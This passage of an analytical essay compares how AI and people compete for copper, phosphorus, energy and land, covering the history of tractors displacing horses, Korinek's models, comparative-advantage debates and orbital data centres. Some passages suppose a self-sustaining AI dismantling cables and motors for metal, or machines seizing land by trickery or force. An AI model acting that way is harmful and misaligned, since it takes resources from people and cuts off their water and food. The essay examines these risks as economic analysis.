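The data-centre figure excludes the power stations and lines that serve the sites. Even so, housing, grids and cars will affect the price of copper far more than AI this decade. An American house contains about 200 kilograms of copper, so the 27,000 tonnes in a 1-gigawatt data centre would be enough for about 135,000 houses.

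Copper could still become scarce. In 2025 the International Energy Agency projected that existing and planned mines would fall about 30 percent short of demand in 2035. S&P Global, a research company, projected in January 2026 that demand would reach 42 million tonnes in 2040, about 10 million more than supply. These gaps would occur if nobody changed their plans, but higher prices would lead companies to open more mines, recycle more and use less copper. New mines take about 17 years on average from discovery to production, which means that much of the expected shortage again comes from the time needed to build.

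Ore in the ground would matter at a much larger scale. Geologists count roughly a billion tonnes of copper as reserves, meaning ore that companies could mine profitably today. Computing that used 10 terawatts of solar power would need about 270 million tonnes for the data centres. The 40 terawatts of panels supplying that power, at about 3 tonnes per megawatt, would need another 120 million. Together, these amounts equal about 14 years of current world demand and 40 percent of reserves. Copper would limit both AI and people's construction at about the same scale as land would.

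### Why metals are not like food and fuel

Copper can be reused, unlike gas that has been burned or bread that has been eaten. A cable still contains all its copper after thirty years, and a recycler can melt that copper down without any loss of quality. People have mined about 700 million tonnes of copper so far, and about two thirds of it is still in use.

Competitive exclusion can still occur over a resource that its users do not destroy, as long as they hold on to it. Algae do not destroy phosphorus, but they hold it in their cells, where other algae cannot use it. In experiments during the 1970s, Tilman grew two species of diatom together. When phosphate was the scarcer of their two limiting nutrients, the species that could live on less of it displaced the other.

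A growing stock of machines holds on to metal in the same way. Suppose data centres expand by 14 percent a year and their equipment lasts ten years. The equipment now reaching the end of its life dates from ten years ago, when builders installed much less. Its metal could supply at most

1 ÷ 1.14¹⁰ = 0.27

or 27 percent of what this year's construction needs, even if recyclers recovered every gram. Mines or other users would have to supply the remaining 73 percent. If growth stopped, recycling could in principle meet the whole need.

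In practice, recycling recovers much less. According to a United Nations report, the world produced 62 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2022, and only 22 percent went through documented collection and recycling. Copper is valuable and easy to separate, so recycling supplies about a third of the copper the world uses. A phone or server contains only traces of gallium and rare earths, which recyclers usually lose.

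Many metals have substitutes. An aluminium cable must be about 60 percent larger in cross-section than a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much and costs less. Smelting the half-tonne of aluminium that replaces a tonne of copper takes about 7 megawatt-hours of electricity, so part of the demand shifts from copper to electricity. Data centres can also use thinner conductors if they distribute power at a higher voltage, which requires less current. Nvidia was arguing for this change when it published the mistaken figure.

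Helium can be used up like a fuel, because any that escapes drifts up through the atmosphere and eventually into space. Chip factories use it for cooling, and hospitals use it to cool the magnets in scanners. The supply is also vulnerable, because a few countries produce most of it. Maruccia's *SK Hynix boss says the memory chip shortage is going to last* mentions a drone strike on a helium facility in Qatar as one threat to chip production. Factories and hospitals can capture and reuse much of their helium if they pay for the equipment.

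### Materials people cannot live without

People need phosphorus to survive. An adult's body contains about 700 grams of it, mostly in the bones, and every cell needs it for DNA. No other element can replace it. Harvests remove phosphorus from fields, and most farmers restore it with fertiliser made from mined phosphate rock. Known reserves would last about 300 years at the current rate of mining, but about two thirds of them are in Morocco and Western Sahara.

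Chipmakers use phosphorus too, but only in small amounts, to adjust the electrical properties of silicon and to etch its surface. Batteries could need far more. Lithium iron phosphate, a common material in batteries for storing solar power, contains about 0.4 kilograms of phosphorus for each kilowatt-hour of storage. A data centre that draws 1 gigawatt and runs on solar power might store enough for 16 hours:

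16 million kilowatt-hours × 0.4 kilograms = 6,400 tonnes of phosphorus

Farmers apply about 20 million tonnes of phosphorus a year in fertiliser, so this amount is negligible. But replacing the batteries for 10 terawatts of computing every 15 years would take about 4 million tonnes a year, a fifth of what farmers use. Fertiliser, and therefore food, could then become more expensive. Battery makers could recycle old batteries or use other kinds, including sodium batteries that contain no phosphorus. Farmers have no substitute for phosphorus, though they can waste less of it and recover some from manure and sewage.

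Competition for materials with today's human-run AI mostly affects living standards, by raising the price of phones, computers and, to a small extent, anything that contains copper. People also depend on copper and memory chips indirectly, through pumps, power lines, fertiliser plants and medical equipment. These essential uses take a small part of the total supply, so governments could reserve enough for them even during a severe shortage. Without such protection, a poor town might have to put off repairing its pumps.

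A self-sustaining AI might have a reason to take metal that is already in use. Copper ore typically contains less than 1 percent copper, while power cables and motors contain far more and don't have to be mined. Dismantling them would interfere with people and could cut off their water and food, even while plenty of copper remained in the ground.

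## How tractors displaced working horses, and whether people could be outbid in the same way

Horses and mules did most of the heavy work on American farms until tractors replaced them. Their number peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and had fallen below 3 million by 1960. Economists and AI researchers often cite this history as a warning that machines could make people too expensive to support. Ecological reasoning fits this case poorly, because tractors burned petrol and diesel and so did not compete with horses for hay and oats. Horse feed was getting cheaper even as the number of horses fell.

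### The change from horses to tractors

A mature farm horse needed the crops from about three acres each year, as well as pasture. According to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode 2001), horses and mules ate the crops from 93 million acres in 1915. Farm animals accounted for 79 million of those acres, and animals in cities and mines for the other 14 million. They ate more than a quarter of what American cropland produced. The area used to feed them fell to 65 million acres by 1930 and 5 million by 1960. Farmers used most of the freed land to grow food and fibre for people, and gave most of the pasture to cattle.

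The first petrol tractors went on sale in 1902 and weighed 9 to 14 tonnes, according to White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*. They could plough, but they were too big and clumsy to weed between rows of growing crops. Ford began mass-producing a small tractor, the Fordson, in 1917 and cut its price from $625 to $395 in 1922. International Harvester's Farmall, introduced in 1924, could work among growing crops. Rubber tyres, available from 1932, made tractors useful for hauling as well. By the early 1940s, most farms no longer needed a horse for any task.

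| | Farms with tractors | Farms with horses or mules | Tractors' share of pulling power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 4% | about 93% | 11% |
| 1930 | 14% | 80% | 40% |
| 1940 | 23% | 72% | 65% |
| 1950 | 47% | 54% | 88% |
| 1959–60 | 72% | 31% | 97% |

Many farmers used both tractors and horses for years. In 1940, four fifths of the farms with a tractor still had horses or mules. The change was much faster in cities and mines. The number of horses kept outside farms fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925.

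### Why the number of horses fell

Few of the displaced animals went to slaughter, at least until the late 1940s. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, federally inspected meat plants slaughtered only 19,000, or 6 percent. The share rose after that but never reached half. Most owners kept their horses until the animals died and did not replace them. The average age of working animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935.

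Olmstead and Rhode explain the lack of replacements with a ratio they call "Dobbin's q", the price of a grown horse divided by the cost of raising one from birth to age three. When the ratio falls below one, buying a grown horse is cheaper than raising a foal, so breeders cut back. In their data, a lasting 10 percent fall in the ratio reduced the number of foals per horse by about 7 to 9 percent. By around 1930, breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million foals a year needed to keep the population steady.

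A farmer would keep an existing horse as long as its work was worth more than its feed and care. A foal's future work also had to cover the cost of rearing it for three years, so breeding became unprofitable long before working horses became worthless. If AI rents fell, owners of data centres would likewise stop building new ones before they shut down those already running.

The spread of tractors even helped the remaining horses for a while. Tractors freed land that had been used to grow feed, and they increased the supply of crops, which made feed cheaper. The price of a grown horse, adjusted for inflation, fell by more than half between 1915 and 1925. Because farmers on the Great Plains had bought tractors, farmers in the South could buy and feed horses for less. This slowed the spread of tractors in the South, but the lower horse prices gave breeders even less reason to raise foals.

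### What horses and tractors competed for

Horses and tractors competed for work, and for the money farmers spent on it. By Gause's test, feed did not limit the number of horses, because it became cheaper while their number fell. One population can therefore displace another without sharing its food or fuel, if both depend on the same people to pay for their upkeep.

Owners decided how many horses to breed, so R* does not describe this kind of competition. In that respect, a working horse is more like a data centre than a person. People decide for themselves whether to have children, and they can own property and vote.

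In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics blogger Noah Smith attributes the horse's decline mainly to the scarcity of urban land for stables and of people's time to look after the animals. The evidence that time mattered is strong. By 1944, American farmers spent about 760 million fewer hours a year caring for draft animals than they had around 1919, equivalent to the work of 380,000 people. Urban land can explain much less, because about seven in eight horses and mules lived on farms in 1910.

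A worker's earnings can stop covering upkeep either because earnings fall or because upkeep becomes more expensive. Outbidding makes upkeep more expensive by raising the price of something people need. Horses' earnings fell because machines took over their work, so they are a poor example of being outbid for food. AI could in principle lower people's earnings by doing their work more cheaply and, at the same time, make their upkeep more expensive by raising the price of energy and land.

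### Korinek's model of people and machines

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, has built a model that covers both possibilities. His first example in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (Korinek, 2019) is horses and people, who lived together to their mutual benefit for centuries until tractors made horses useless in farming. His model treats people and machines symmetrically. Both work, and both use part of the economy's output to maintain themselves and multiply. People need food and machines need electricity, but Korinek told the Darden School of Business that the two have the same basic economic function.

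In the version that Korinek (2018) presents in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, total output is

Y = F(A_h L_h, A_m L_m, T)

L_h and L_m are the amounts of human and machine labour, and A_h and A_m are their productivities. T is anything in fixed supply, such as land or energy. People and machines divide the whole output between them, and each population grows or shrinks depending on how much each member receives.

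To find out when machines help people, Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, uses a simpler version in which machines can do everything people do:

Y = T^α × (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

Here α is the share of output that goes to whoever owns T. Because T is fixed, doubling the number of workers less than doubles output. Let s_h be the upkeep of one person and s_m the upkeep of one machine. Machines increase the number of people the economy can support only if

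(1 − α) × A_m / s_m > A_h / s_h

Each side of the condition compares a worker's productivity with its upkeep. The factor (1 − α) appears because a new machine shares the fixed land or energy with everyone else, so it adds less output than the average worker. If the condition fails, each extra machine uses more output than it adds, which leaves less for people.

Suppose T is 1, α is one half, and a person's productivity and upkeep are both 1. Machines then help people only if they produce more than twice as much per unit of upkeep as a person does. Machines that produce 1.5 times as much would still crowd people out. The table shows what happens when machines produce four times as much.

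| | No machines | Machines, people own T | Machines, machines own T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| People supported | 1 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Machines supported | 0 | 0.67 | 4 |
| Share of upkeep that a person's wage would cover | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

In the second column, the economy supports a third more people than it did without machines, even though the wage has halved. Three quarters of their income comes from owning T. The third column uses the same technology, but machines own T. A person's wage would cover only an eighth of upkeep, so nobody could live on it.

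The model assumes that people multiply until they have only enough to survive, which has not been true in rich countries for a long time. But the result doesn't depend on this assumption. If the population stayed at 1 in the second column, each person would have 1.25 units instead of 1.

In the model, an economy can also function without people. Machines in the third column produce only for other machines, contrary to some economists' argument that machines will always need human customers. Korinek suggests that machines might gain control of the fixed resources lawfully, by being more productive or more patient investors than people, or might take them by trickery or force.

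If machines keep becoming more productive, both the value of human labour and the number of people fall towards zero in the model, with three exceptions:

- People keep all income above what the machines need for their upkeep.
- Machines have no use for any of the fixed resources that go into the goods people consume.
- Machines cannot make something they need without human labour.

In the second exception, the niches do not overlap at all. The third is the kind of dependence Hutchinson described among plankton. Human-run AI currently fits the first and third exceptions, but a self-sustaining AI would not fit the third.

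Korinek treats people as a single group, but "people own T" could mean that everyone owns a little or that a few people own nearly all of it. The difference is important because someone who owns nothing has to live on the wage, which covers only a quarter of upkeep in the second column. Such people could therefore be outbid long before any machine owned property.

Korinek identifies the scarcity of fixed resources as the danger to people, and proposes three remedies. Governments could pay everyone a subsistence income, which might become cheaper as technology reduces the cost of living. They could reserve a share of some fixed resources for people by giving them restricted property rights. Or they could steer technology towards machines that harm people less.

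### Comparative advantage

Machines have made workers much richer in the past. NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI* explains that after the Industrial Revolution, factories and machines multiplied faster than workers did, so labour became scarce and wages rose. Living standards in advanced economies have since grown about twentyfold. AI could end the scarcity of labour, because companies could produce more human-level intelligence on demand.

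Noah Smith argues that people might still have well-paid work even if AI were better at everything. His argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that workers should do the job for which they give up the least valuable other work. Suppose an AI system produces $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, while a human doctor produces $200. If the same computing power could produce $2,000 an hour in electrical engineering, using it to treat patients would produce $1,000 less, so the AI should do the engineering and the human doctor should treat the patients.

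The argument depends on a limit on the amount of AI that doesn't also limit people. Smith proposes computing power, since human brains don't need chips. The current memory shortage is one example. Energy doesn't qualify, because people need it too. Smith accepts that if companies could always turn more energy into more computing power, letting people starve and using their energy for AI could be profitable.

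When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had said good jobs were possible, not guaranteed, and that the real economic danger was AI using up land and energy. He put this more strongly that August in *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* (Noah Smith, 2026), where he wrote that the fundamental danger is that "humans will be outcompeted for scarce natural resources." He recommends sharing AI's income with everyone or reserving enough natural resources for people. He supports limiting data centres in the long run, but warns that banning them now would remove the main source of American economic growth.

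Smith's examples of people losing resources are better precedents for outbidding than the history of the horse. He notes that farm businesses use most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short, and that growing crops for export may have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. In both cases, distant buyers could pay more than local people, which shows that markets can take necessities away from people without any new technology.

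### Objections to relying on comparative advantage

Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who writes about AI, gives several practical objections in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* (Newman, 2024). Patients may refuse a human surgeon, however cheap, if an AI surgeon saves more lives. Explaining a task to a person can take longer than having an AI do it. Jobs could also change too fast for people to retrain. The first two objections are weaker if AI is so scarce that people can afford to use it only for the most valuable tasks. The third still applies, and Smith shares that concern.

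Newman's main objection, made in emails published as *Conversation with Noah Smith* (Newman, 2024), is to ask why someone who cared only about maximising wealth would spend resources on keeping people alive instead of building more chip factories. Smith had pointed out that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, which might keep computing power scarce. Newman replied that the world could still build more factories in total, and Smith agreed. A shortage of chips can protect wages for a time, but protecting them permanently would require a limit that investment cannot remove.

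Smith and Newman ended up largely agreeing. If some natural limit holds AI back, people should have plenty of work. If none does, governments could impose a limit by restricting the energy that data centres use, or they could share out the wealth. Newman doubts that a natural limit will last. He also points out that once Smith relies on governments to prevent starvation, his argument becomes political rather than economic.

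A 2026 article on the economics website Econlib repeated the case for comparative advantage and added that the growth of computing power has a physical limit, because transistors can shrink only about 140-fold before they reach the width of an atom. But that figure compares widths, and chips spread transistors over an area, so a 140-fold reduction in width would fit about 20,000 times as many in the same space. The article also cites a 2025 model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which wages fall to the cost of the computing power needed to replace a worker. If that cost becomes very low, people can keep their jobs and still earn almost nothing.

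Comparative advantage determines who should do which task, but it doesn't guarantee anyone a living wage. About a fifth of Africa's population is undernourished, though most of these people can do useful work.

People have advantages over horses. They can use new tools, and a farm worker who drives a tractor produces far more than one who leads a team of horses. They can learn many kinds of work. They also own today's AI and may spend the income from it on things other people make, such as live music. Horses kept a similar role after tractors took over farm work. The United States had about 5.3 million horses and other equines in 1999, roughly a fifth of the 1918 farm total, and their owners kept almost all of them for recreation.

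The uneven abilities of early tractors delayed the replacement of horses by a few decades but did not prevent it. Early tractors ploughed well, hauled badly and could not cultivate growing corn. Manufacturers fixed these weaknesses one at a time, and horses lost their remaining jobs as they did. This history weakens the common reassurance that people are safer than horses were because engines could replace horses in every task, whereas AI will be much better than people at some tasks and only slightly better at others. That unevenness would protect people permanently only if some valuable tasks stayed beyond AI or if customers insisted on a human.

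Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, accepts the arithmetic of comparative advantage but objects that it assumes the workers on both sides go on existing. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky), he gives the example of two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, one needs 26 hours to make them and the other needs 50. If each makes more of what it is relatively good at and they trade, they need only 25 and 45 hours, so even the less productive country gains. But the calculation doesn't include the cost of the workers' upkeep or what someone else could do with their land.

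Yudkowsky gives two examples. In the first, owners may stop paying to feed a horse because its work is worth less than its hay. In the second, European colonists could have traded with Native Americans, but they could gain more by interfering with them and taking their land. His criticism of the argument from comparative advantage is sound in both cases. Comparative advantage can't settle whether an AI would take land, because that depends on the AI's goals and power.

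### When a wage no longer covers upkeep

A person can keep a job and still be unable to live on it. Suppose energy is someone's only expense. They need 50 units a day, including the energy used to produce their food and heat their home, and they earn $40 a day.

When energy costs $0.10 a unit, upkeep costs $5 and leaves $35 of the person's $40 wage. Above $0.80 a unit, the wage no longer covers upkeep. At $2 a unit, upkeep costs $100, $60 more than the person earns. The person may still have a comparative advantage in the job, because the AI has more valuable things to do, but no employer would pay $100 for $40 worth of work.

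Wages could rise along with the price of energy. Smith expects a society made rich by AI to pay far more for haircuts and medical appointments. In this example, the wage would have to reach $100 a day when energy costs $2. The danger is that energy prices will rise faster than wages, so higher wages alone would not show that people are safe.

If a unit is a kilowatt-hour, 50 units a day is about 2.1 kilowatts, less than the 3.6 kilowatts that a person in the average country uses outside the body. Upkeep would cost about $72 a day at $1.43 a kilowatt-hour, the most an operator could pay for electricity when renting out an existing accelerator for $2 an hour. But the market price would not stay that high while companies could build solar farms that generate electricity for a few cents. A lasting price of $2 a kilowatt-hour would require a shortage of something companies cannot simply build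 more of, such as land or copper. On the earlier estimates, that might happen once computing used tens of terawatts. Before then, any outbidding would mostly result from construction delays.

### Owning what becomes scarce

The result changes if the person owns some energy, or land that produces it. Let Q be the number of units the person owns each day and p the price of a unit. The money left after upkeep is

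40 + p × (Q − 50)

| Units owned per day | Left over at $0.10 | Left over at $2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $35 | −$60 |
| 30 | $38 | $0 |
| 50 | $40 | $40 |
| 80 | $43 | $100 |

The price doesn't affect someone who owns exactly 50 units, but someone who owns more gains when AI companies bid the price up, just as homeowners in Ashburn could profit from data-centre developers while tenants could not. If each horse had owned the three acres that grew its feed, it could still have eaten after tractors took over all its work.

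The kind of assets people own matters, as well as the amount. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model an economy in which AI takes over more and more tasks and the supply of one factor, such as minerals or land, is fixed. Wages eventually fall to the level of the return on machines, even if some tasks always remain for people. Investors keep adding machines until each earns only an ordinary return, but nobody can add more of the fixed factor. In one simulation, its owners receive 10 percent of output. At that share, if output grew tenfold, the income from each acre or tonne would too.

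Shares in AI companies may therefore protect people less than a stake in land or energy. AI companies have to buy energy, so a price rise that makes it harder for shareholders to meet their living costs can also reduce the companies' profits. Shares still help if AI companies own their power supply or face little competition. The result depends on the fixed factor being scarce. Korinek and Suh also find that wages can rise again if AI speeds up research enough, but they do not combine the two effects in one model.

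In his emails to Newman, Smith suggests nationalising natural resources and paying the proceeds to everyone, as Alaska does with part of its oil income. He thinks this would be easier than making AI public property and would have the same result in the long run. The fund would give everyone a stake in the scarce resources, including people too poor to buy one. To support the person in the example, who would need another $21,900 a year at $2 a unit, it would have to pay far more than Alaska's usual $1,000 to $2,000 a year. A payment fixed in dollars could also become too small as energy prices rose, but one that grew with the income from natural resources would at least rise with them.

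A reserved share avoids this problem by guaranteeing a quantity instead of a sum of money. Fifty units a day cover upkeep whatever the price of energy. It is harder to decide whether people should be allowed to sell their units. If they could, someone in debt might sell energy needed for heating, and AI companies might buy up the reserve a little at a time. But a ban on sales would prevent people who need less than 50 units from profiting from the rest. Governments could compromise by letting people sell what they have left at the end of each day but not their right to future supplies.

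Steering technology may sacrifice more output than reserving resources. Korinek and Suh calculate the pace of automation that would make wages grow fastest. This slower pace would keep wages rising instead of collapsing, but the economy would eventually give up almost all the output full automation could have produced. Reserving resources lets automation continue and gives up only what AI could have produced with those resources.

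The share of energy reserved for people could still be large. Fifty kilowatt-hours a day for each of eight billion people is about 17 terawatts, and people use roughly 20 terawatts today. A reserve of that size would leave AI little of the existing supply. AI companies would then have to produce most of their own energy, depending on who enforces the property rights, and preferably without taking land or materials that people need.

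## Computing in orbit as a way to separate the two sets of needs

AI companies could avoid using farmland, power lines and cooling water by putting solar-powered computers into orbit. In ecological terms, this would be partitioning by place, with people keeping the resources on the ground and AI running on sunlight above the atmosphere. So far only small test satellites have flown, and the larger plans depend on much cheaper rockets.

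### What has flown and what companies propose

In November 2025, the American startup Starcloud launched an Nvidia H100, the first data-centre processor in orbit, on a 60-kilogram satellite. According to Observer's *Starcloud CEO Philip Johnston on Putting the First A.I. Data Center* (2026), the company used the satellite to train a language model on the works of Shakespeare.

On 1 October 2026 Google launched the first satellite of Project Suncatcher, its research programme on orbital computing. The satellite carries four of Google's own AI chips (TPUs). Its solar panels supply only about 1 kilowatt, which is less than one H100 chip needs on the ground, counting its share of server and cooling power. Later that month Gemma 4, running on one of the chips, responded to its first prompt with a haiku, according to The Vanguard USA's *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 on a TPU in orbit*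 (2026). The satellite can run only one chip at a time, for about 20 minutes, though Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?* gives the limit as 15 minutes, after which the chips have to cool down.

In May 2025, the Chinese company Adaspace launched 12 satellites that process data in orbit. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) describes the company's plans as similar to the American ones.

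| Developer | Flown | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Starcloud | One satellite with an H100 | 88,000 satellites, 20 gigawatts |
| Google | One satellite with four TPUs | Two linked satellites in 2027, later clusters of 81 |
| Adaspace | 12 small computing satellites | 2,800 satellites |
| SpaceX | No data-centre satellites | Up to 1 million satellites |
| Blue Origin | No data-centre satellites | 51,600 satellites |

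SpaceX has the largest plan. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, authorised it to launch up to a million Starmind computing satellites. SpaceX must have the first in service by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035 and all of them by 2040, or it loses the licence, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026). Elon Musk, its chief executive, has promised a first launch in late 2027, according to The Straits Times' *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centre*. Each satellite would generate up to 250 kilowatts, so a million could generate 250 gigawatts, more than four times the average power of the world's data centres in 2025.

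Amazon, which owns a rival satellite network, suggested that deployment could take centuries, according to *Data centres in space?* (Mathur). The number of flights needed does look very large. Starcloud expects to fit 50 of its planned three-tonne satellites into one Starship, the reusable rocket that SpaceX is developing. If Starmind satellites were as compact, launching a million would take 20,000 flights. Satellites in low orbits last about five years, so keeping a million in service would take 4,000 flights a year, or 11 a day. SpaceX launched 12 to 16 Falcon rockets a month in 2025, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026).

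### Sunlight and heat in orbit

Above the atmosphere, a surface facing the Sun receives about 1,360 watts per square metre. Many proposals use a dawn-dusk orbit, which passes near the poles and follows the line between day and night, so the panels are almost always in sunlight. Google's researchers estimate that a panel there receives up to eight times as much solar energy a year as one at mid-latitudes on the ground.

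The advantage over a good solar site is smaller. Manufacturers rate panels in sunlight of 1,000 watts per square metre, so a capacity factor of 25 percent corresponds to an average of about 250 watts:

1,360 ÷ 250 = 5.4

A panel on the ground also lasts 25 years or more, while one in orbit lasts only as long as its satellite. The orbital panel receives about as much sunlight in five years as the ground panel does in 27. Computing in orbit therefore saves land and batteries, but it doesn't reduce the number of panels needed over time.

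Getting rid of heat is harder than on the ground. A satellite has no air or water around it to carry heat away, so the heat can leave only as infrared radiation. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the amount:

power per square metre = ε × σ × T⁴

Here ε is the emissivity (how well a surface radiates compared with an ideal one), σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and T is the temperature in kelvins. A surface at 330 kelvins, or 57 °C, with an emissivity of 0.9 sheds

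0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 330⁴ = 605 watts per square metre

A flat panel radiates from both sides, so 1 gigawatt requires

1,000,000,000 ÷ (2 × 605) = about 830,000 square metres, or 0.83 square kilometres

That panel has 1.65 square kilometres of radiating surface, counting both sides. A real radiator would need more because sunlight and the Earth also warm it. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) gives a figure that allows for this heat and for the rest of the satellite's power use. It is 2.5 square kilometres of radiating surface for each gigawatt delivered to the computers, even with hotter radiators at 350 kelvins. The solar panels would cover another 5.6 square kilometres, compared with 97 for a solar farm on the ground.

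Hotter radiators can be smaller, but the chips must be hotter than the radiators for heat to flow out. Starmind's radiators measure 110 square metres and radiate from both sides, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. To shed 250 kilowatts, they would have to average about 113 °C, which is too hot for most processors. At 350 kelvins (77 °C), they would shed about 170 kilowatts, minus any heat they absorb from outside. The computers will probably have to use much less than the panels' peak power, unless the published area leaves out part of the radiators.

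### What launch would have to cost

Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, the paper behind Project Suncatcher, estimate that orbit could become competitive if launch prices fell to $200 per kilogram. They start from a satellite in SpaceX's Starlink internet network that weighs 575 kilograms, generates about 28 kilowatts and lasts five years:

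575 × $200 ÷ (28 × 5) = about $820 per kilowatt per year

American data centres pay $570 to $3,000 a year for each kilowatt of electricity. The calculation leaves out the cost of building the satellite and is not presented as a full economic analysis.

Launches currently cost $1,500 to $2,900 per kilogram, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*. SpaceX's prices have fallen by about 20 percent each time the total mass it has launched has doubled. If that continued, SpaceX would have to launch another 370,000 tonnes, or about 1,800 Starship flights, to reach $200 per kilogram. Google's researchers think prices could fall to that level by around 2035.

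Starcloud expects its computing costs to match those on the ground in mid-2028. But it may struggle to launch its satellites, because launches will be difficult to book once SpaceX retires the Falcon 9 that year, according to Dina (2026) in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*. Musk has predicted that orbit will be the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years. SpaceX was more cautious in a May 2026 securities filing, warning that its timeline depended on "unproven or new innovations".

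Turyshev, who works at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculates that computing in orbit would break even at $250 to $1,000 per kilogram, which has to cover both building and launching the satellite. Much of the disagreement between estimates comes from different assumptions about how much a satellite weighs for each kilowatt it supplies.

| Basis | Kilograms per kilowatt | Launch cost of 1 gigawatt at $200/kg | At $2,000/kg |
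|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's target | 10 | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| Starcloud's planned satellite | 15 | $3 billion | $30 billion |
| Existing Starlink satellite | 21 | $4 billion | $41 billion |
| Turyshev | 34–59 | $7–12 billion | $68–118 billion |

The two lowest figures are company targets, and the Starlink satellite carries no AI computers. Turyshev's estimate deserves more weight for now because it includes radiators, shielding and the gradual wear of solar panels. Better designs could lower that estimate. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026), for instance, proposes combining solar cells, chips and radiators in the same panels.

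### Radiation, repair and data links

Radiation seems manageable in low orbits. Google's researchers fired protons at a TPU to imitate the radiation in space. They expect a chip behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimetres of aluminium to absorb about 750 rad (a unit of radiation dose) in five years. The tested TPU's memory began to behave irregularly at 2,000 rad, and radiation caused no permanent failure even at 15,000 rad.

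Radiation can also corrupt a calculation without warning. The researchers measured about one such error for every 17 rad, or nine per chip per year. This hardly matters when a chip answers separate requests, but a training run on 10,000 chips would have about ten errors an hour. Radiation is stronger in higher orbits. At 1,600 kilometres, *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) estimates 1,000 rad a year, even behind a 20-millimetre shield of water and aluminium.

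Technicians can replace a failed chip on the ground, but operators of orbiting computers would have to launch spares. Turyshev calculates that computing would cost 27 percent more over a five-year mission if a tenth of the satellites failed each year.

Data links are a greater obstacle for training, which spreads work over thousands of machines that constantly exchange results. Van Berkel compared 8,000 racks of servers on the ground with 8,000 satellites connected by lasers like Starlink's. The ground network could carry about 3,000 to 13,000 times more data per second between its two halves. He estimates very roughly that training in orbit would cost more than 100 times as much as on the ground, and thinks even ten years is an optimistic estimate for making it competitive.

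Google wants to fly its satellites only 100 to 200 metres apart, where lasers could carry about 100 times as much data as Starlink's. It has reached eight times Starlink's rate in the laboratory. Answering users' requests in orbit is much easier than training, because a single satellite could handle each request and the text takes little capacity to send. Van Berkel considers this use promising. Part of AI's work might therefore move to orbit while training stays on the ground.

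### What people and AI would still share

Orbital computing would need no farmland for solar panels, no cooling water and almost no power from the grid once in space. It would still need chips and memory from the same factories. It would also lose metals that could be recycled from a data centre on the ground, because satellites burn up in the atmosphere at the end of their lives. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, 1 gigawatt of computing would lose about 40,000 tonnes of material every five years.

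Launch fuel is a smaller problem. A Starship flight burns roughly 1,100 tonnes of methane, the main component of natural gas. Musk has proposed launching a million tonnes of satellites a year. At 200 tonnes per flight, this would take 5,000 flights and about 0.2 percent of the natural gas the world produces each year.

Low orbits could become crowded much sooner. Starlink has about 11,000 satellites, while SpaceX, Starcloud and Blue Origin together propose more than 1.1 million computing satellites. Many of these would use dawn-dusk orbits, which Earth-observation satellites also use. A collision can scatter debris that destroys other satellites, whoever owns them, and in the worst case sets off a chain of collisions. Such damage would be a form of interference. Below about 600 kilometres, the thin air pulls most debris down within years, but higher up it can stay for decades or centuries.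 The FCC requires SpaceX to submit a final debris plan before it launches any Starmind satellites above that altitude.

Radio spectrum should be less contested if lasers work as planned. The FCC allows Starmind to use two radio bands to control its satellites, but only as a backup, according to Voice&Data's *SpaceX gets US clearance for 1 mn orbital data centre satellites* (2026). Starmind's data would still travel to the ground through Starlink, which uses radio to reach its customers. Satellites also leak radio waves and give off infrared light, which both interfere with astronomy.

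Satellites release aluminium oxide when they burn up, which can affect the upper atmosphere. Van Berkel cites a simulation by American government scientists in which 10,000 tonnes of satellites burning up each year changed high-altitude temperatures by up to 1.5 °C and altered the Antarctic ozone hole. Musk's proposal would eventually bring down 100 times that mass every year.

### When computing would leave the ground

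Companies will start building data centres in orbit once that is cheaper than building on the next available site on the ground. Computing would leave the ground altogether only if building in orbit were also cheaper than refitting existing data centres.

Chips cost about the same on the ground and in orbit, so the comparison depends on the other costs. Suppose a building lasts 20 years, a satellite lasts five, and investors expect a 10 percent return. Turyshev estimates that a ground site costs $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt without its chips, which works out to about $1,200 to $4,700 a year. Van Berkel's figures for electricity, staff and upkeep add about $900 a year. The table shows the most a company could pay per kilogram to build and launch a satellite and still match those costs.

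| Satellite mass per kilowatt | To match a new ground site | To match an existing site with new chips |
|---|---|---|
| 15 kilograms | $520–1,410 | $230 |
| 40 kilograms | $200–530 | $85 |

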